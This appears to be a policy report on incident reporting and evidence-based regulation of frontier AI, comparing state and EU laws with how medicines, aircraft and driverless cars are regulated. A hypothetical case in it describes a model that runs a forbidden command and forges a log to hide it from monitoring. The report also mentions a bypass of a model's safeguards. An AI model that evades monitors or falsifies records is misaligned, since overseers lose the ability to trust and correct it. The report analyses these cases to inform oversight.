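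The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

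SB 53 lets large developers set their own danger thresholds. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines make safety promises enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to keep those promises vague.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. Its main addition is a new office, to be funded by large developers, inside the state's financial regulator. The governor signed the original act in December 2025, and the amended version became law in March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and published what the act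 requires, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that legislators in California and New York had considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea.

The EU's AI Act reaches further. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are separate from the postponed ones for high-risk uses. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Signatories send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office,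 but don't need the office's approval to release the model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus models the Commission designates |
| Main publications | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
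| What counts as an incident | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by models | As in California | As in California | Death, serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious security breaches |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
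| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The information on the Illinois penalties is from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

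The American fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million (0.005% of revenue), while the EU's is $600 million (3%). California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but their main fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

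### One incident, from discovery to a possible new rule

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams. They describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who files and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how far a danger must have developed to be covered, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. They divide a danger's development into four stages: a hazard (a flaw in the system), a situation that exposes the flaw, a near miss, and an event that causes harm.

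Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. The model tends to work around obstacles, which is a hazard. Staff expose this hazard by letting the model operate servers on which a monitoring program blocks certain commands. On 1 March 2027 the model runs a forbidden command and forges the log to hide it. An engineer notices the forgery that afternoon. This is a near miss because nobody has been harmed.

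The company now has to decide whether the event is a "critical safety incident". The three states define this in nearly identical terms, as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
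- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause could apply here. The company's safety team may think it applies, because a model that hides a harmless command could also hide a dangerous one. Its lawyers may reply that the model was finishing a routine task and that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased. If the lawyers win the argument, the company files no incident report. The state might still learn of the event from the next confidential summary, but only if the company included it in a risk assessment.

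If the safety team wins, the company must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The 72 hours run from when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the starting time could be disputed. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require the company to explain the cause or say how many hours the model had worked without trouble. Without those hours, the state cannot calculate a failure rate, the problem Mengesha and colleagues identified with raw incident counts. The EU's Code calls for more, including an analysis of the cause and regular updates until the company has resolved the incident.

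California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 gives the office no power to make the company fix the model or stop using it. The incident would next appear, without the company's name, in annual reports due from California and New York on 1 January 2028. The first Illinois report is due a year later, 22 months after the engineer found the forged log. By then the company would probably have replaced the model.

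Changing the rules would usually require a new law. The New York office and the Illinois agency can recommend amendments in their annual reports. California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year, but it advises only on which models and developers the law should cover. It has no mandate to recommend a wider definition of an incident, even if the evidence showed that companies were leaving out important failures.

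New York's law comes closest to the evidence cycle because its office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including more information after an incident. If several companies reported forged logs, the office could probably ask for causes and hours of use without new legislation. But none of the three laws specifies a result that would automatically tighten or relax a developer's duties.

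### Failures that the definitions miss

Some of the most informative failures would go unreported under the American systems. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to death, injury or a catastrophe, and by then the thieves could have made any number of copies. The EU's Code would require a signatory to report such a theft within five days of learning of it, even if no one had been harmed. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes thefts that cause property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and does not affect what the company must report.

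The laws would probably also miss the hospital attack described at the start of this report, which an evidence-led regime was supposed to pick up at the first break-in, at one small clinic. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed the model, the attack would therefore fall outside the definition, even if it crippled all forty hospitals.

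These high thresholds exist to spare companies from reporting every complaint about a chatbot and to keep a small state office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. A broader system would need some way to sort reports. However, catastrophes are so rare that a system limited to them may collect almost nothing for years, and regulators could learn little from the lack of reports about whether the models were safe. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents partly because people can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

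Even a good definition is of little use if the people who know about a failure do not report it. Wei and Heim note that information about incidents may be scattered among users, victims and companies, and that some developers have no channel through which users can report harm. California lets members of the public report directly to the state, but they cannot see what a model does on its developer's servers. Employees can, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer from another team who found the forged log might have to rely on more general whistleblower law. According to CSIS, RAISE contains no whistleblower protections.

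Companies also have to consider whether an honest report could be used against them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom succeed at both helping an industry learn and punishing the companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reports. In US aviation, NASA collects voluntary reports on behalf of the regulator. California's reports similarly go to an emergency agency that does not license or inspect AI companies, and they are exempt from public records requests. But the agency may share them with other parts of government, and SB 53 does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, who also enforces the law.

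### What the authorities have learned so far

California has opened its reporting system. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for developers and the public but gives no count of the reports received. The state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Companies in New York and Illinois have not yet been required to file reports.

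Official evaluations have gone further than incident reporting, but they rest on agreements with the companies rather than on these laws. According to CSIS, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let CAISI examine models before release. Anthropic had used this kind of arrangement before it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, the government effectively took the model offline.

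### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

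Accounts of the government's reason differ. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, states that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for needing the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both news agencies had seen the letter. The most likely explanation is that Lutnick named the category of risk that export law required him to name, without giving the facts behind it. This fits the complaint in Anthropic's statement that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

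The facts came out later, mostly from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

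On 26 June the government let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often.

None of the three state laws would have required anyone to report Amazon's discovery, because it involved no injury, no catastrophe and no deception by the model. In Wei and Heim's terms, it was closer to a hazard than an incident, yet it led to the most drastic action the US government had taken against an AI model.

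The government also had no published test for deciding how serious the finding was. Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what standards and evidence the department had used and whether other public models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The second question is about marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues wanted regulators to consider. If Anthropic's results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere. A standing procedure could have required officials to compare the model with others before they shut it down, or within a few days afterward.

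Export control was also a poor fit for the danger because it sorts users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had for years treated remote access to software as outside export control. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

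The government's tests do not explain why it lifted the controls. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were not the problem, or CAISI's tests did not measure what worried Lutnick. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 30 June letter, lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

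The government's best defence is that it needed to act quickly. If the bypass had given attackers a new and powerful weapon, officials could not have waited 15 days for a report to a Californian emergency agency that could not have stopped the model anyway. Officials may also have had classified information. Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days to a mistaken suspension, but a mistaken release might have done irreversible damage.

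A government can have both emergency powers and a procedure for using them. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and, where necessary, require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first open a discussion with the developer and can make the developer's promises binding. The Commission probably could not do all this within a few hours, but the developer knows beforehand who will decide and on what legal grounds.

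Spencer Fane reports that after the suspension, OpenAI initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers, at the government's request. The president's executive order still described such cooperation as voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

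## What medicines, aircraft and cars show

When US officials suspended Fable 5, they had no published test for judging the danger and no established way to restrict only one use of the model. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars have had decades to develop both. All three industries combine controls before and after release, but in different proportions. A new medicine needs government approval, the government and the manufacturer share the work of certifying an airliner, and an American carmaker certifies its own cars.

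### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the US first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works and which side effects are common. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

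These trials are still small compared with the number of people who may later take the drug. The Hospitalist reports that most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will develop liver failure. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case beforehand, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people.

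The FDA therefore continues to collect evidence after approval (post-market surveillance). Manufacturers must pass on reports of side effects, doctors and patients can send in their own, and the agency searches insurance and medical records for patterns. It also orders further studies. It required at least one for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. If it finds a problem, the FDA can warn doctors, require a boxed warning (the most serious kind) on the label, or push for the drug's withdrawal.

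The FDA quite often has to act on safety problems after it has approved a drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. HealthDay (2017) reports 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which together affected 32% of the drugs.

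Only 3 of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and most of the others remained useful once doctors knew more about the risks, so the study does not show that the FDA wrongly approved a third of all new drugs. However, it could count only known dangers, and some take a long time to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites earlier research in which half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction.

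Drugs approved on weaker evidence seem to have more safety problems later. For serious diseases, the FDA sometimes grants accelerated approval on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. Downing and colleagues found more safety problems among these drugs. In a later group of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 36 needed safety action afterwards, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*). That count includes milder warnings, so it isn't directly comparable with the 32%.

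Downing and colleagues also found more problems among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, but fewer than half as many among drugs it reviewed in under 200 days, so fast reviews are not necessarily careless. Perhaps easy cases go through quickly, while reviewers facing a deadline approve some doubtful ones. If so, the same could happen under schemes such as the American AI Security Act, which would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline.

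### Vioxx and the need for a comparison group

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The next year, Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it. The FDA added information about heart risks to the label in 2002, but Vioxx stayed on sale.

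The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. The Vioxx group had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the US.

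Doctors had not noticed because the difference between the two groups was small, about 7 extra events per 1,000 patients per year. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra heart attack or stroke in nearly three years, probably in somebody old enough to have had one anyway. Reports of individual cases are good for finding unusual injuries, but when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, the extra cases can look like ordinary ones. Detecting the increase requires a comparison with similar people who did not take the drug.

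*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a reporting system for AI harms because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them. Such reports would probably reveal that an agent had deleted a company's files. But if a chatbot slightly raised the risk of suicide among millions of users, reports of individual suicides could not show how large the increase was, or whether there was one at all. To find out, regulators would need to compare the chatbot's users with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

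The Vioxx case also led Congress in 2007 to give the FDA clear power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. Previously, the agency had often had to negotiate them. Merck agreed the same year to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Lawyers had some chance of winning those cases because the placebo trial had measured the harm.

### Aircraft

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify its design. The agency and the manufacturer agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the aircraft meets them. The FAA also certifies the factory, the airline and the pilots.

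The usual standard for a failure that would destroy an aircraft is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could show this with test flights, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead work out which combinations of smaller failures would destroy the aircraft, measure how often each part fails, and add backups until the combined probability is low enough. The safety case for the invented cyberattack model uses the same kind of argument, but aircraft engineers have much better figures.

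Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and manufacturers must report certain faults. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to stop flying it.

Much of the most useful information comes from people who nearly had an accident. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

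The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved an accident or a crime. In return for waiving some penalties, the FAA gets around 100,000 reports a year.

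A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't write rules or fine anyone, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend. It publishes what it thinks caused the accident and recommends changes, and the Department of Transportation must respond to the recommendations made to it. By law, claimants can't use the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies and crews can help investigators with less fear that the conclusions will cost them money. Claimants can still sue them using other evidence.

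Airlines must also look for hazards themselves, through a safety management system. Suppose an airline's flight recorders show that its pilots often land too fast at one airport. The airline estimates how likely this is to send an aircraft off the end of the runway and how bad that would be. It changes the approach procedure, then checks the recorders again to see whether fast landings are rarer. If they aren't, it tries something else. The FAA required large airlines to have such systems by 2018, and a 2024 rule extended the requirement to charter operators and some manufacturers. Stoica's proposed "AI Safety Management System" uses the same term and has much the same purpose.

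This method works because investigators have studied enough accidents to know which small deviations come before them, so an airline can know that fast landings are dangerous without having a crash itself.

### How the checks on the 737 MAX failed

US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to employees of the manufacturer. This makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency could not hire enough specialists to repeat their work. But these employees check their own company's product, and the FAA sees much of the evidence only if the company passes it on.

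Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. During development, Boeing allowed MCAS to move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design and to act at low speeds as well as high ones. FAA engineers who had assessed the milder version did not receive a full account of the stronger one. MCAS could also activate on the signal of a single sensor, without the backup that aviation safety normally depends on.

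Boeing assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and it persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft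 three days later, after most other countries had done so.

The MAX was a failure of delegated certification, as people usually say, and Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The second crash was also a failure of control after release. The FAA did not ground the aircraft despite four months of evidence, including a numerical forecast of further deaths. An if-then rule for AI could fail in the same way if officials can satisfy it by promising a future fix while the danger continues.

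### Cars and recalls

American carmakers don't need approval for a new model. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, for example on brakes and airbags, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The agency buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a car fails to meet a standard, or has any other defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix it for free. This is called a recall, even if the fault is in software and can be fixed without the owner taking the car anywhere.

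NHTSA also collects crash data, which can lead to new standards. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, began as an optional feature. Because manufacturers had been free to experiment with it, the agency could compare vehicles with and without it. NHTSA estimated that it prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes for ordinary cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles, and then required it on new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year.

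Recalls work less well when the manufacturer doesn't disclose a defect. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. People inside the company had known about the switch for about ten years. NHTSA had received complaints about airbags that didn't inflate, and in 2007 it considered investigating but decided not to. General Motors' compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

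### Driverless cars: an AI system under measured rules

Driverless taxis are probably the clearest example of an AI system that governments already regulate based on its results. California adopted its latest rules in April 2026, and they set out a sequence of permits. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

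The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. In the cities where Waymo runs driverless taxis, human drivers are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. A company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. The state therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case at first, and then on the cars' record in service.

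Companies with permits therefore have to report crashes, system failures, miles driven, and any time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Those still testing must also report hard braking, which the state defines by how sharply and for how long the car slows. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV used to learn about stranded cars from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. A stopped car that delays an ambulance may do serious harm without appearing in crash statistics.

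The new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or hours. The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem. Under the old rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act. In August 2023, the DMV persuaded Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to halve its fleet after its cars were involved in several disruptive incidents.

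That October, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. It never recovered the permit, and General Motors later closed the service. If a regulator bases its rules on evidence from the company, hiding evidence has to have worse consequences for the company than a bad result would.

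### What the driverless record shows

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, has analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that they had 0.67 crashes causing an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had. They had 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or a death.

The human figure comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where the service operates. Waymo excluded freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raised the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo counted its own crashes from federally required reports, and included those in which another driver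 was at fault.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash reports are public, the company publishes its mileage, and researchers can download the data behind the comparison. The analysis still has limits. The benchmark is an average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so the analysis does not show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo combines many software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. It also says that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance.

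The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules at the time made driverless car companies report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes in their final sample would have been reported.

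On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The 81% figure is reassuringly close to Waymo's 82%, but the studies are not fully independent because both use Waymo's mileage and some of the same crashes.

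Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies because federal rules do not require them to disclose their mileage. Without mileage, crash counts have the same weakness as raw counts of AI incidents. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of California's 572 driverless car crashes in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo operates by far the largest driverless fleet in the state, so these figures do not show that its cars crash more often per mile.

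### The November 2026 freeway ban

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. None of the cars hit anything and nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

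The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because neither Waymo's analysis nor the insurers' study covers freeways. A system can be much safer than people in the conditions researchers have studied and still have a dangerous fault elsewhere. The DMV let Waymo continue its service on city streets, where the evidence was good, but stopped it on freeways, where there was little evidence and the recent incidents were worrying.

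Someone could object that the department overreacted, especially since a video of the second incident had spread widely. In July, Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, had warned against judging these cars by a single viral video instead of data from millions of miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The DMV has not published a rate of such incidents per freeway mile or compared it with the rate for human drivers, some of whom also drive into construction zones.

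But the department had more evidence than one video. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, and that the November incidents happened after it had taken corrective action. This showed that the first remedy had not worked. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported a new recall of all 4,488 cars. Waymo's documents listed eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

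The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't specified how many successful test miles would be enough, so the company can't be certain when the ban will end. But it knows much more about what it has to fix than Anthropic did when the government suspended Fable 5.

### Which of these conditions general-purpose AI meets

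*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The same can be true of policies from other industries. Rules for medicines, aircraft and cars are easier to base on evidence because people can count how much the public uses these products and largely agree on which outcomes are bad, and because most accidents do limited damage.

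General-purpose AI meets the first condition in part. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can count conversations or tasks. But conversations and tasks differ in risk far more than miles do, since one user may ask for a recipe while another gives the model control of a company's accounts. Even Waymo had to adjust its figures to allow for busier streets. An AI developer would have to sort tasks by danger before a rate of harm would be informative, and might have to read private conversations to do so. If the model's weights are public, nobody can count all its uses.

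People also agree on only some of the outcomes of AI use. It is easy to tell whether an airbag opened, and police record injuries in roughly the same way whether or not a human was driving. It is similarly clear when an AI agent deletes the wrong files. People disagree much more about whether a chatbot has manipulated someone or made them too dependent on it. Even when everyone agrees that an outcome is terrible, as with a suicide, they may disagree about whether the chatbot contributed. The insurers' researchers could compare driverless cars with a benchmark of about 222 billion miles of human driving, but few uses of general-purpose AI have a comparable benchmark.

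The analogy with AI is weakest when it comes to limits on damage. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Vioxx probably harmed far more people, but one patient at a time, and the harm largely stopped when people stopped taking it. Many AI accidents are limited in the same way, but an epidemic engineered with AI would not be, because withdrawing the model would not stop the disease.

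How well AI meets the conditions therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Can anyone count it? | Do people agree on what counts as harm? | Is the damage from one accident limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes, in miles | Yes | Yes |
| Office agent on its developer's servers | Yes, in tasks | Mostly | Usually |
| Chatbot that gives personal advice | Yes, but conversations vary greatly in risk | Only for the worst outcomes | Yes, for each user |
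| Model with public weights | No | Depends on the use | Depends on the use, and nobody can recall the model |
| Model that could help someone make a pathogen | Only if the developer recognises the attempts | Yes | No |

A government could regulate AI agents that do office work much as California regulates driverless cars, with staged release, mandatory reports of failures and usage, and restrictions on particular tasks. For AI that gives personal advice, it would need comparison groups like the one that revealed the heart risks of Vioxx. Neither method is enough for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, so regulators have to act on test results and near misses instead.

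Regulators of aircraft and driverless cars try to prevent the worst accidents by acting on near misses, as the DMV did in November. The department could judge how serious those incidents were because it is well known what happens when a car hits a construction worker. Nobody has seen an AI model go from a worrying test result to causing an epidemic or escaping human control, so officials have much less basis for deciding which test results count as near misses.

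## Can testing before release show that a model is safe?

Regulators who want to prevent the worst AI accidents have to rely on test results. Some pre-deployment evaluations measure capability, with testers trying as hard as they can to get a model to do something difficult, such as break into a well-defended network. Others measure what a model tends to do without that effort from testers, for example whether it admits that it failed to finish a task. Testers also attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold.

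A bad result in any of these tests is more informative than a good one. If a model breaks into a realistic simulated network, it can probably break into similar real ones. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts, withheld a tool that criminals would supply, or stopped one attempt short of success.

### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the most that a clean record can establish. Suppose testers run a model n times and it never fails. If every run has the same chance p of failing, and no run affects another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is the value of p at which

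(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a million uses, it could still fail about 300 times, or it might never fail. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once per million uses, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. The acceptable failure rate depends on how serious the harm is, since few people would withdraw a model over 300 rude replies, but even one usable recipe for a pathogen could be too many.

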